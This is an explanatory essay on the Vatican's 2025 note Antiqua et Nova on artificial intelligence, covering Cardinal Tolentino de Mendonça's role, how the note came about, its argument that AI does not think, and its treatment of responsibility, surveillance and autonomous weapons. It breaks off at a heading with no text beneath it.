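# Cardinal José Tolentino de Mendonça and Antiqua et Nova, the Vatican's 2025 note on artificial intelligence

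## The cardinal, his office and how the note came about

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* is a note of 117 paragraphs on the relationship between artificial intelligence and human intelligence. Two departments of the Vatican's central administration, called dicasteries, issued it jointly on 28 January 2025: the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, which oversees Catholic teaching, and the Dicastery for Culture and Education. The note argues that AI systems perform tasks but do not think, that only people can bear moral responsibility for what these systems do, and that every use of AI should respect human dignity. Its Latin title comes from the opening words, "with wisdom both ancient and new", which echo a verse in Matthew's Gospel.

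José Tolentino de Mendonça, a Portuguese cardinal and prize-winning poet, is one of the note's four signatories. He signed because he heads the Dicastery for Culture and Education, one of the two departments whose heads signed the text.

### The cardinal and his dicastery

Tolentino de Mendonça was born in Funchal, on the island of Madeira, on 15 December 1965 and spent his early childhood in Angola, where his father was a fisherman. In 1990 he became a priest and published his first book of poems. He trained as a biblical scholar, took a doctorate at the Catholic University of Portugal in 2004, and later served there as vice-rector and as dean of theology. Pope Francis had him preach the 2018 Lenten retreat to the Curia (the Vatican's central administration) and put him in charge of the Vatican's archive and library from September of that year. Francis made him a cardinal in October 2019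 and prefect, or head, of the Dicastery for Culture and Education on 26 September 2022. Since June 2024 he has also been a member of the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, the other department behind the note. He has continued to write, and published a new poetry collection in 2024.

His dicastery began work in June 2022, when Francis merged the Pontifical Council for Culture with the Congregation for Catholic Education, and it still has a section for each. The education section sets principles for Catholic schools and universities. The culture section handles the Church's relations with artists, writers and scientists, and with people of no religion. AI concerns both sections. *Bishop Tighe* (Watkins, 2025) is the full text of an interview that Bishop Paul Tighe, the secretary of the culture section, gave to Vatican News when the note came out. Tighe said teachers were asking what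 AI could do for education and whether it would make education less personal.

Tighe also founded the dicastery's Centre for Digital Culture, according to the Catholic magazine Commonweal. The Centre invited a group of North American theologians, philosophers and ethicists to study AI, which they did for several years before writing a book, *Encountering Artificial Intelligence*, which went online in December 2023 and carries a 2024 date in print. Two of the group's members work at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University in California, whose *How Should Faith Encounter AI?* describes the group's aims. The group started from Francis's idea of a "culture of encounter" and examined how existing AI applications affect human relationships in areas such as medicine, government and the family. It also considered more speculative questions about personhood, consciousness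 and the kinds of relationship people could have with even the most advanced AI.

The dicasteries cite this book twice in the note, in footnote 14 for about a hundred pages on what a human person is and in footnote 98 for another hundred on ethics. Both citations are for further reading and don't mark borrowed passages. The book was clearly part of the preparation, but the footnotes don't show how much of the note's wording or reasoning came from it. The group's second volume, Scherz and Green's *Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in December 2025, too late to have influenced the note.

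### Drafting, approval and authority

Francis approved the note on 14 January 2025, at an audience with its four signatories, and ordered its publication. Two of them were prefects, Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández for doctrine and Tolentino de Mendonça for culture and education. The other two were secretaries, the officials next in rank, Monsignor Armando Matteo of the doctrinal section and Bishop Tighe of the culture section. They dated the text 28 January, the feast of the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. Antiqua et Nova uses his account of the intellect to explain human intelligence.

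The note's drafters are unknown. The published text credits none, and Tighe named none in his interview with Watkins, which is the nearest thing to a drafting history. He described the note as a synthesis of reflections on AI that had been "developing organically" for years in different Vatican offices and in Catholic universities. The idea, he said, was to put them in one place and give them a common view of what makes people human. He said the note came when it did because ChatGPT had made AI tools available to ordinary users and because bishops on their regular visits to Rome kept asking for guidance.

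The note's 215 footnotes fit that description. They cite Francis's speeches and letters on nearly every page, and at least one quotation is connected to the cardinal's own department. Paragraph 42 contains the central test for any new technology, which is whether it respects human dignity and increases its expression. The words are Francis's, from an address he gave in March 2023 to the "Minerva Dialogues", a meeting sponsored by the Dicastery for Culture and Education, according to *AI and the Vatican*, a commentary on the note. Tolentino de Mendonça had been the dicastery's prefect for six months by then.

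By signing the note, Tolentino de Mendonça took official responsibility for the whole text, but his signature does not show which passages are his. Although he is a poet, the literary quotations in paragraphs 27 and 28 cannot be safely attributed to him. The line "poetry and love are necessary to save our humanity" comes from Francis's 2024 encyclical *Dilexit Nos*, and any of the four signatories, or an unnamed drafter, could have chosen the quotations from Dante and the French poet Paul Claudel. Evidence of the cardinal's personal emphases has to come from his own speeches.

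The dicasteries wrote the note "especially" for people who pass on the faith, such as the parents, teachers, pastors and bishops listed in paragraph 5. They also wanted it to be accessible to anyone who thinks technology should serve the human person and the common good. *AI and the Vatican* contrasts it with the doctrinal office's other notes of recent decades, which often corrected errors or restated disputed points of faith and morals. The main purpose of this note is to explain to believers and non-believers what AI is and how to use it well.

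A note comes from a Vatican department and ranks below an encyclical, which is a letter that a pope issues in his own name and one of the weightiest forms of papal teaching. The Viennese ethicist Filipović, in *Antiqua et nova*, classes this one as a "doctrinal note". Although Francis did not issue it as his own text, his approval makes it official Church teaching and more than the opinion of four officials. The dicasteries present the section on practical questions as "not exhaustive" and as a service to dialogue (paragraph 49). Tighe said more than once that the note was not, and could not be, the final word, because the field was still emerging.

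### From the Rome Call to the commission of 2026

The Vatican has worked publicly on the ethics of AI since at least September 2019, when the Pontifical Council for Culture co-sponsored a seminar on the common good in the digital age. The council was one of the two bodies later merged into the cardinal's dicastery. On 28 February 2020, the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's advisory body on bioethics, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government. The Rome Call is a voluntary pledge to develop AI according to six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy.

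In 2024 Francis himself addressed artificial intelligence three times in six months. His message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January was titled *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*. A message on communications followed on 24 January, and the dicasteries took from it the phrase "wisdom of the heart", which recurs from the note's introduction to its last pages. On 14 June he spoke to the G7 leaders at Borgo Egnazia in southern Italy, at the invitation of the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni. The note, published seven months later, brings this material together. Francis had already made most of its policy points, and its main addition is the long philosophical account of intelligence that now underlies them.

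Francis died in April 2025. Tolentino de Mendonça was among the cardinals who elected his successor, Leo XIV, who gave AI a higher place in Church teaching than Francis had. Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity") is dated 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*, the letter on labour and capital with which Leo XIII began modern Catholic social teaching. The Vatican published it on 25 May. Rowlands, a Durham University theologian who helped to launch the encyclical, describes it in *The story of Pope Leo's landmark text on AI technology* (2026) as Leo's first social encyclical, on what it means to be human in a time of AI. The pope draws on two biblical building projects, the tower of Babel and the rebuilding of Jerusalem. El Pregonero's *La IA debe ser un instrumento para lograr el bien común* (2026) covers a November speech in which Cardinal Michael Czerny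 explained that both were collective efforts, and that what matters is how people built and what came of it. The builders of Babel wanted total control over their own future, without God. Czerny asked his audience, a European AI forum, to think about what they wanted to build before considering the tools they had.

The encyclical now outranks the note on the ground the two share. It came with a new institution as well. On 3 May 2026 Leo approved an Inter-Dicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and the founding decree, Czerny's *Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi* (2026), lists seven member bodies:

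- the Dicasteries for Promoting Integral Human Development, for the Doctrine of the Faith, for Culture and Education, and for Communication
- the Pontifical Academies for Life, of Sciences and of Social Sciences

The head of each body appoints its representative, so Tolentino de Mendonça chooses the one for his dicastery. The decree gives him no larger role. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, which Czerny heads and which had no part in issuing the note, was chosen to coordinate the commission for one year, renewable. After that the pope will assign the role to one of the participating institutions, again for a year. The coordinator's job is to get the members to share information on their AI projects, including policies for the use of AI inside the Vatican. The decree does not authorize the commission to give the members orders.

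Czerny still leads the commission. News reports, including Catholic Culture's *Cardinal Czerny warns of ‘new forms of slavery’ in AI age*, call him its president, a title that does not appear in the decree. The commission first met on 17 June 2026. According to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026), the members described what each was already doing and discussed possible first steps: a map of existing initiatives, guidelines for using AI within the Holy See, and perhaps a website. They planned to meet again in mid-July.

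Six months on, the commission has few visible results. "We are only just beginning," Czerny told the broadcaster Rome Reports in an interview released on 6 December and summarised in InfoVaticana's *Czerny, sobre la comisión vaticana de IA* (2026). The commission meets about once a month, with the Secretariat of State, the Secretariat for the Economy and the government of Vatican City attending as observers. The guidelines and the website are still in preparation. In June the members spoke of guidelines for the Holy See, but Czerny now hopes to propose some for local churches too, so that administrators, priests and ordinary Catholics use AI well. He also wants to ask dioceses in different countries what they are already doing.

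### Three terms, and the order of the argument

Three ideas from Catholic social teaching recur throughout the note, and the dicasteries mostly take them as familiar.

Human dignity is the worth every person has from being made in the image of God. It does not depend on skills, achievements or success, and paragraph 34 explicitly applies it to people who cannot exercise their abilities, such as an unborn child, someone unconscious, or an older person who is suffering. This matters for AI because a society that measures intelligence by performance may come to measure people the same way.

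The technocratic paradigm is Francis's name for the habit of treating all the world's problems as solvable by technology alone, and so putting efficiency before people (paragraph 54). The dicasteries use the term for a way of thinking and do not oppose technology itself. They count science and technology as part of human collaboration with God (paragraph 2).

Subsidiarity is the principle that decisions belong at the lowest level able to take them well. Antiqua et Nova applies it to AI in paragraph 110, giving a role to everyone from individual users and families to companies, governments and international organisations. Filipović finds this inadequate because the note neither discusses global regulation nor proposes what to do about the few powerful companies whose control over AI it criticises in paragraph 53. His criticism is slightly too strong, since paragraph 46 calls for regulatory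 frameworks that hold companies and other legal entities accountable. But the note doesn't say who should write those rules or how to enforce them.

The note starts from old wisdom and uses it to examine the new technology. Filipović points out that this reverses the order in the Gospel verse behind the title, which puts the new first. After a short introduction, paragraphs 7–12 describe how AI researchers have understood intelligence as the ability to produce suitable responses, however a system arrives at them. Paragraphs 13–35 compare this with a Christian account of human intelligence and conclude that AI should be seen as a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it. Paragraphs 36–48 turn to ethics and argue that only persons can answer for what AI does, because only they have freedom and a conscience. Paragraphs 49–107, half of the note, apply this to ten areas, including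 work, medicine, education, surveillance, war and the worship of God. The last ten paragraphs return to the wisdom of the heart.

Each stage of the argument depends on the one before it, so a reader who rejects the Christian account of the person also rejects the dicasteries' main reason for what follows. That reader may still accept the practical advice. *AI and the Vatican* points to a "striking similarity" between several of the note's ethical principles and the AI recommendations that UNESCO and the UN General Assembly published between 2021 and 2024, which do not rest on Christian theology.

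## Why the note says AI is not intelligence in the human sense

It is easier to judge how much of the argument needs Christian belief with the steps in a list. Paragraphs 7–35 of the Vatican's note come down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI researchers call a system intelligent if it gives the right responses, however it arrives at them (paragraphs 7–11).
2. Human intelligence belongs to the whole person. People grasp truths as well as reasoning towards them, and they do so in a living body, among other people, and out of a desire for what is true and good (paragraphs 13–29).
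3. AI systems compute over data and have no body, no relationships and no desire for truth (paragraphs 30–33).
4. A person's worth does not depend on ability, so it is dangerous to define intelligence in a way that invites people to rank one another by performance (paragraph 34).

*Antiqua et Nova* concludes that AI performs tasks but does not think (paragraph 12), and that it is a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it (paragraph 35).

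The note's conclusion contains two claims. Paragraph 35 only compares AI with people, which leaves open the possibility that AI thinks in its own way. Paragraph 12 makes the stronger claim, ruling out machine thought altogether, and the dicasteries state it before giving any of their account of the mind. Most of the objections below weaken paragraph 12 more than paragraph 35.

### Where the premises come from

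*Antiqua et Nova* bases its account of AI research on two documents from the 1950s. Alan Turing's 1950 article in the journal *Mind* is the source of the Turing test, which counts a machine as intelligent if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. John McCarthy and his colleagues, in their 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth, described their problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human being. The dicasteries object that "behaviour" here means only success at particular intellectual tasks and leaves out abstraction, emotion, creativity, and any moral or religious sense. They accept this standard as a way of evaluating systems, but call it reductive (paragraph 11).

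*Antiqua et Nova* takes its alternative from much older writers, relying mostly on Aquinas for the philosophy. Aristotle's remark that "all people by nature desire to know" makes the wish to understand part of being human. Augustine, cited in footnote 16, connects this to theology by saying that human beings are in the image of God through whatever raises them above the animals, which he calls reason, mind or intelligence.

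Aquinas held that people have one intelligence, which operates in two modes. *Ratio* is reasoning step by step, and *intellectus* is seeing directly that something is true. A student uses ratio when she checks each line of a proof, and intellectus if she then sees why the theorem had to be true. According to paragraph 14 of the note, intellectus also "precedes and grounds" argument, since nobody can start reasoning without already seeing something to be true. *From Angels to Artificial Agents?* (Haselager, 2024) quotes a passage where Aquinas compares reasoning to understanding "as movement is to rest, or acquisition to possession". Footnote 18 of the note cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* as a modern parallel to the distinction. The parallel is loose, because Kahneman's fast thinking is often wrong, while intellectus is by definition a grasp of truth.

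The note's insistence on the body also comes from Aquinas. Antiqua et Nova describes a human being as a single nature, both material and spiritual, whose spirit does not have its "normal mode of knowledge" without a body (paragraph 17). Its examples of intelligence therefore include an artisan who sees a form in raw material and a friend who knows the right word to say (paragraph 27). People also learn from an illness or a sunset (paragraph 33), while AI systems learn from datasets, which contain only records of what people have lived through (paragraph 31). Thomas Banchoff, who reviewed the note for Commonweal, argues that putting the software into a robot would not change this, because the union of spirit and matter in a person is different in kind from any combination of software and hardware.

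### AGI, superintelligence and the body

Paragraph 9 defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a single system able to perform any task within the scope of human intelligence. It also mentions superintelligence, which would surpass human intellectual capacities. The dicasteries call these possibilities hypothetical and make no forecast about them. Their argument doesn't depend on one, because they hold in footnote 10 that even if a future AGI appeared truly intelligent, it would "still remain functional in nature". Passing every test would show how well a system performs, but the dicasteries don't base their distinction between AI and human intelligence on performance. Banchoff credits the note with casting doubt on the prospects for truly human-level AGI, but the note doesn't predict that AI will fail to match humans at tasks.

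In footnote 12, *Antiqua et Nova* says that anyone who speaks of machines "thinking" in everyday language should mean calculative thinking, not critical thinking, and that a machine's "logic" is only computational logic. It describes human thought as a creative process that "eludes programming". But *Antiqua et Nova* has already granted in paragraph 8 that AI systems suggest solutions their programmers never anticipated. Novelty therefore can't be what separates human thought from AI, and the footnote doesn't explain what else "creative" means.

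Antiqua et Nova criticizes transhumanism and posthumanism in footnote 9. Transhumanists expect technology to free people from their biological limits, while posthumanists expect it to change people so much that they are no longer human in the present sense. The dicasteries think both movements treat the body as an obstacle. They reply that the body shares in the image of God and so has dignity of its own. This objection concerns what people should want, so it would stand even if every transhumanist prediction came true.

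### Human worth and the warning against idolatry

Paragraph 34 implies an argument by contradiction. If a person's worth depended on what he or she can do, an unconscious patient, who cannot reason, choose or talk to anyone, would have no worth until waking up. The dicasteries take that to be plainly false. Worth must therefore rest on something the patient still has, which for them is being created in the image of God.

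Augustine found the image of God in reason, which raises a difficulty because the patient is not reasoning. *Antiqua et Nova* addresses this in paragraph 15, which says the capacity to understand belongs to human nature "whether exercised well or poorly". Edward Feser, a philosopher in Aquinas's tradition, makes a similar distinction in Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*. He argues that skill in mathematics or language comes from intelligence, and that immaturity or brain damage can block the skill without affecting the intelligence itself.

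Paragraph 34, though, offers very little evidence about whether machines think, and works better as a warning about how people treat each other. A belief can have bad effects and still be true. And if human worth never depended on ability, a machine that really did think would not lower anyone's worth. A reader could therefore accept all of paragraph 34 and still decide that AI thinks.

The warning against idolatry in paragraphs 104–107 builds on the idea that AI is a product. The dicasteries write that some people are tempted to turn to AI for meaning that only God can give, although people designed it, trained it on human writing and keep it running. Scripture forbids putting a manufactured thing in God's place. AI may be more seductive than the idols in Psalm 115, which have mouths but do not speak, because AI can speak or seem to. When people revere AI, humanity ends up worshipping itself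 and becomes "enslaved to its own work" (paragraph 105).

The dicasteries support their warning against worshipping AI with the claim in paragraph 12 that AI cannot think, but the warning does not need that claim. Christians believe that angels are intelligent and still may not worship them, so the warning would hold even if AI could think.

### If the performance matches, what is missing?

The best-known recent case for the functional view is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes, starting from the premise that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. In a line that Feser quotes, they call intelligence "a functional property that can be realized in different substrates", which is nearly word for word the view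 the dicasteries reject.

They grade the evidence in tiers, which Johnson summarises for the University of California. The lowest tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next includes gold-medal olympiad results and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans achieve. By February 2026 frontier language models had met the standards of every tier except the top one. The authors set aside many other human qualities as inessential to general intelligence, whereas the dicasteries consider a body and relationships part of human intelligence.

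Feser first argues that the definition is circular, because "cognitive" tasks are usually just tasks that take intelligence. He says it is also too broad, since a perfect imitation of intelligence would satisfy it, just as "yellow metal" fits both gold and pyrite. And it lists what intelligence leads to, such as mathematics and science, without saying what intelligence is. Feser defines intelligence as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. He argues that computers can't do this because they respond only to the physical form of symbols, not to their meaning. He compares AI to stage magic. Better tricks are more convincing, but anyone who knows how they work knows they aren't magic.

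The complaints about the definition are fair, but Feser's comparison with magicians is weaker. We know how card tricks work, and that real magic would need some other means, but we don't know in comparable detail how people understand a sentence. Brain cells also respond to electrical and chemical signals rather than meanings, so if Feser's argument worked against computers, it would seem to work against brains too. Feser can accept that because he follows Aquinas in holding that the intellect is immaterial, but a reader who thinks intelligence comes from the brain alone has no reason to. Comparing test scores will not settle this central disagreement. Banchoff, arguing from the Christian side, calls it "an article of faith" that intelligence arises solely from the physical operations of the brain. The opposite view also needs an argument, and the dicasteries mostly cite authorities for it.

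Feser's account also assumes much less than the note's. His definition mentions concepts, propositions and inference, but not the body, friendship or love. If he is right, paragraph 12 is true, but most of paragraphs 16–29 does not explain why.

One can also deny that present AI systems understand anything without believing in an immaterial soul. Haselager, who works on AI and cognition at Radboud University, distinguishes smartness, which is solving problems, from understanding, which is grasping what they are about. He thinks AI has made rapid progress in smartness and none in understanding. He cites errors as examples, such as when he told a chatbot in 2020 that he had lost control over his fingers and it suggested looking for them on a hand. As he expected, systems now make far fewer such mistakes, so his argument has to rest on how they work, which he describes as correlations between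 words. His view of present systems supports the dicasteries, but he contradicts them about AGI because he considers it "entirely reasonable" that scientists will one day explain understanding and build it.

Footnote 10 raises a further difficulty, because its claim looks immune to refutation if no behaviour could ever count as evidence of thought. Chen and colleagues say that sceptics who always predict failure "just beyond current achievements" are defending a dogma. The dicasteries have a partial defence, because footnote 10 contains no prediction of failure that they would have to revise as AI improves. Feser likewise says his own position is a conceptual point about how computers work, not a hypothesis.

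But if AI's successes cannot weaken the note's claim, its failures cannot support it either, and the dicasteries sometimes rely on those failures. In paragraph 32 they write that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", which is an empirical claim that a later system could overturn. We also cannot directly observe other people's thoughts, yet we accept that they think. The dicasteries could answer that people share a nature and need not pass a test, which is how they treat the unconscious patient. That explains why a person counts as a thinker without any evidence from behaviour, but not why overwhelming evidence from behaviour should count for nothing in a machine.

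### Aquinas's angels

One objection is that if bodiless minds exist, lacking a body can't show that AI does not think. Aquinas, the note's own main authority, believed in such minds. He held that angels have no bodies and think better than people do, grasping truth at once without reasoning from one thing to another. In a passage that Haselager quotes, Aquinas says their power of knowledge belongs to the same genus as human reason and differs from it as the perfect differs from the imperfect. In footnote 34, the dicasteries themselves quote an early Christian writer who found human souls worthy of "conceptions like those of the angels".

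Philosophers were comparing computers with angels long before ChatGPT. In *Artificial Intelligence and Angelology*, a paper for the Twentieth World Congress of Philosophy, Kainz compared read-only memory to the ideas angels have from their creation, and computer networks to the angelic hierarchies. *Artificial Intelligence and Thomistic Angelology*, a published rejoinder, argued that the gap between computers and angels cannot be bridged because angels know by intuition and do not reason in steps. In Aquinas's terms, a computer performing its operations looks more like a person using *ratio*, or step-by-step reasoning, than like an angel.

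The most useful version of this argument is by the philosopher Dhananjay Jagannathan, in an essay for Public Discourse (2024). He taught a seminar on Aquinas's angels to explore the nature of AI, and told his students at the start that he worried his scepticism about AI was a prejudice in favour of creatures like himself. To avoid that prejudice, he looked for a definition of mind that would fit angels as well as humans. His definition requires two kinds of freedom from material limits: an intellect that can grasp the nature of things, and a will that sets its own purposes. He argues that language models still don't have minds by that standard, because they recombine what people have already said about the world and want nothing. He compares their output to an echo in a cave, which does not mean that the rocks are speaking.

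He also reports Aquinas's view that angels only simulate human speech when they visit people, because real speech needs a body. This slightly weakens the dicasteries' argument, since an angel's simulated words have a mind behind them. Showing that a system simulates language therefore does not by itself show that nothing is thinking.

The dicasteries can reply that they were describing human intelligence. The phrase "normal mode of knowledge" leaves room for souls without bodies, and footnote 28 says only that separation from the body is not natural to a human soul. This reply supports paragraph 35, because something without a human body does not have human intelligence, but it does not support paragraph 12. If AI doesn't think at all, the reason must be that it lacks understanding or a will, as Jagannathan says, rather than that it lacks a body.

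The note has sections on embodiment and relationships, which Filipović, in his essay for Santa Clara University, considers central to its account of what makes humans unique. An Anglican critic writing as cadoyle nonetheless complains that the note gives these topics too little attention and intelligence too much. The complaint is partly justified, because neither section does much to support the claim that AI cannot think. A contributor to AI and Faith objects that the dicasteries treat AI as a tool, and argues that it is an emergent phenomenon with evolving forms of agency. The dicasteries' answer depends on who sets AI's goals, which is part of their argument about moral responsibility.

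### What the mathematics of 2026 changes

Some of the note describes current AI, and such descriptions quickly become outdated. In paragraph 8, Antiqua et Nova calls current systems "narrow AI", typically built for "specific and limited functions" such as translating or answering questions, and says that most of them rely on statistical inference rather than logical deduction.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that dates from 1859. He had found it with Claude, the company's general-purpose AI model. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed the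 next day that every step was valid. The word "narrow" no longer describes such a system. Although Claude's training was statistical, the proof is a logical deduction and belongs in the top tier of the scale published in *Nature*.

But the proof illustrates the philosophical claim rather well, because there is no version that a person can read. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt to write one passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but do not yet know why. In Aquinas's terms, this looks like ratio that does not lead to intellectus.

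The example has two limits. First, the discovery seems to have involved something like insight. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, but credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. If a graduate student had made that suggestion, we would readily say the student had seen something. Second, the note treats ratio and intellectus as two modes of one intelligence, so the dicasteries cannot grant AI real reasoning and deny it only the grasp of truth. They have to say that the 17 million lines involved no reasoning in the full sense, only the "computational logic" of footnote 12. That position is consistent, but it is harder to believe than it was in January 2025.

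Paragraph 32 of the note also blurs the distinction between kind and degree. It describes AI's computational abilities as "only a fraction" of the capacities of the human mind, which sounds like a difference of degree. *AI and the Vatican* describes the difference as "one of substance, not of degree", and compares AI to a high-speed train, which is much faster than a person on foot but still needs someone to decide which cities it should connect. The comparison fits Alpöge's part in the proof quite well. It shows that people choose the goal, but leaves open whether AI thinks.

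### What the encyclical adds

Pope Leo's encyclical leaves the dispute roughly where it was. Francis Clooney, a Jesuit and professor of divinity, writes in Harvard Divinity School's *HDS Professors Clooney, Zegarra Reflect on Pope Leo's AI Encyclical* that it "does not actually tell us much about AI". Leo admits that AI is hard to define and that definitions soon go out of date, and he refers readers to other Vatican documents, including Antiqua et Nova, for an account of its nature. On Clooney's account, then, the pope keeps the note's description and offers no rival definition. Leo's remark about definitions going out of date also applies to paragraph 8 of the note. A commentary also titled *Magnifica Humanitas*, like the encyclical, finds that the encyclical differs from the note mainly in scope, apart from its higher rank.

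## Why only people can be responsible: decisions, surveillance and weapons

Somebody has to answer for what AI systems do, whether or not machines can think. In paragraphs 36–48 of Antiqua et Nova, the two dicasteries argue that only a human being can bear this responsibility, and set out a test for people to apply to any use of AI.

### The test and the moral agent

Antiqua et Nova denies that technology is neutral, because people build it for a purpose and their view of the world shapes it (paragraph 36). Footnote 86 quotes Francis telling the G7 that every technology arranges power, because it lets some people do things and stops others. In paragraph 40 the dicasteries write that AI, "like any product of human creativity", can serve good or bad ends. This is compatible with paragraph 36, although it sounds like the claim that technology is neutral. People who build a database of movements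 have already decided that movements are worth recording, whether the database is then used by doctors to trace an epidemic or by police to trace dissidents.

Anyone judging a use of AI must therefore consider its end, its means and the view of the human person built into it (paragraphs 41–42). All three must respect human dignity and promote the common good. The third is the least familiar. For example, an employer may want good staff and obtain its data lawfully, but use software that scores applicants only on how many hours they will work. The end and the means may be acceptable, but scoring people this way still treats them as quantities of labour. The test applies to developers, owners, operators, regulators and users (paragraph 43).

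Antiqua et Nova describes a moral agent in paragraph 39 as someone who decides freely and accepts the consequences. It adds that only a human being is self-aware enough to hear and follow a conscience. The note concludes in paragraph 44 that "full moral causality" belongs to persons and not to artificial agents. It doesn't explain what partial moral causality would be, or whether an AI system could have it.

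Even a reader who rejects the premise, suspecting that some future system could be free or self-aware, can accept the practical rule. If companies could blame their software, they would have less reason to make it safe, and an injured person would have nobody to claim against. Both problems would remain even if the software could think. Employers answer for their employees in much the same way. The dicasteries come close to this argument in paragraph 111, where they quote the philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev's remark that it is "unworthy to transfer responsibility from man to a machine".

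The rule is harder to apply when an AI system is opaque. The dicasteries acknowledge that people often cannot follow how a deep neural network reached its answer, and that the results may show only in the medium to long term (paragraph 44). We normally blame people for what they could foresee and control, and a doctor who follows an unexplained recommendation can do little of either. Antiqua et Nova still holds people who use AI and follow its results responsible for the power they have delegated (paragraph 46). They chose to rely on the system, even if they don't understand it.

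This works better for the directors who bought the system than for a junior doctor who had no say. The dicasteries partly allow for that by asking for accountability at every stage, from development to use. They also ask for transparent, robust systems and warn users against depending too much on AI. In paragraph 47 they describe responsibility as care for others, so finding somebody to blame afterwards would not be enough.

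### A hospital ranks its patients

Suppose a hospital has 200 patients waiting for an operation and can perform 40 a month. It buys a system that ranks the patients using their medical records, and a surgeon approves the list.

The first thing to consider is the purpose. Treating the sickest people sooner is a good purpose. Filling the operating theatre with the quickest and most profitable cases is not, because Antiqua et Nova rejects choosing patients "based predominantly on economic measures or metrics of efficiency" (paragraph 75). The word "predominantly" leaves room for some attention to efficiency, which a hospital with 40 places cannot avoid.

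The means can fail even if the end is good. If the designers judged how ill patients are by the cost of their past treatment, those who could not afford much care would look healthier than they are and drop down the list. The dicasteries warn that such errors multiply, turning individual injustices into social inequality. The system's view of the person can also be at fault. Ranking patients only by expected years of life gained will tend to put old and disabled people last, and paragraph 75 says that optimising resources must not penalise "the most fragile".

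Paragraph 74 of Antiqua et Nova says that decisions about treatment must stay with a human being and "should never be delegated to AI". If a surgeon has ten minutes to review a system's ranking of 200 patients and cannot tell why one is twelfth and another ninetieth, the system has made the decision, even though she signed off on it. To satisfy the rule, she would need the reasons for the ranking, time to check it and the authority to change it, and a patient would need to be able to ask her about it.

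The test doesn't give her the right order. The most fragile patient may also be the least likely to survive surgery, and the dicasteries offer no way to weigh fragility against the chance of survival. They also don't discuss what to do if the system's rankings save more lives than surgeons' own. Their rule would still let her follow the system's good advice most of the time, since they welcome AI as an aid to diagnosis and care in paragraph 72. The harm would come when she overrules the system and is wrong. The dicasteries would presumably accept that harm, but they don't explain why a patient should accept it.

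### Surveillance, scoring and corporate power

The dicasteries apply similar reasoning to personal data, which they say expresses people's relationships and can give others power over them (paragraph 90). AI can infer how someone thinks and behaves from very little information (paragraph 92). Privacy therefore protects a person's inner life, including conscience and religious belief, as well as facts they would rather keep secret. The dicasteries accept that some surveillance is legitimate, but they rule out surveillance that exploits people, restricts their freedom or benefits a few at the expense of the many, and they ask regulators to watch for overreach (paragraph 93).

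Paragraph 94 of Antiqua et Nova raises two objections to social scoring, which means evaluating people on their behaviour, characteristics or history. The first is that the data may carry society's prejudices. Better data could fix this, but the second objection would apply even if the score were perfectly accurate. People are free and can change, so their past should not deny them the chance to do so, and an algorithm must not exclude mercy or forgiveness. For example, a landlord's software might correctly report that a man failed to pay his rent five years ago. A landlord who meets him can decide to trust him anyway, but if the software rejects him automatically, nobody has the chance to forgive him.

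This argument has a limit, because lenders, courts and employers have to use people's records to some degree. The dicasteries urge caution about delegating such judgements but do not forbid using records.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a few companies control the main AI applications and no individual can fully oversee the datasets behind them (paragraph 53). The dicasteries fear that this lack of clear accountability will let companies manipulate public opinion and democratic processes for their own benefit. The test itself also gives reason for concern, because if developers build their view of the person into their products, a few developers can spread their view to everyone who uses those products.

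The dicasteries also count environmental damage among AI's harms (paragraphs 95–97). AI can help forecast extreme weather and save energy, but it also uses a lot of energy and water, which a word like "cloud" tends to hide. The dicasteries ask for more sustainable systems and add that technology alone will not solve ecological problems.

### Weapons that choose their targets

Lethal autonomous weapon systems identify and strike targets without direct human intervention. Paragraph 100 repeats Francis's call to reconsider their development and prohibit their use, beginning with greater human control. It quotes his rule that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." The dicasteries accept that AI's analysis could help countries seek peace and security (paragraph 99). They don't call for a ban on all military AI, but they want "the highest levels of ethical scrutiny"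 for uses other than autonomous weapons (paragraph 103).

Antiqua et Nova makes two arguments against autonomous weapons. The first, again about responsibility, is that these weapons lack the human capacity for moral judgement, so nobody makes a moral decision about the particular person who dies. The second is that they make war easier to start, which undermines the principle that war is a last resort in self-defence, and could set off an arms race. This second argument also applies to some weapons that people do control. Paragraph 99 also includes Francis's complaint that remote control distances operators from the devastation they cause.

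Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that machines do not panic or take revenge, and so might kill fewer civilians than frightened soldiers do. If true, this would be a serious reason in favour of them, but it would not answer either argument, because a more precise weapon still makes no moral judgement and may make war more tempting. The disagreement is over whether it matters who decides to kill, apart from how many people die.

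"Human control" also needs a definition, which the note doesn't give. An officer who approves a machine's targets every few seconds has too little time to judge each one, like the surgeon with ten minutes for 200 names.

### Misuse or loss of control?

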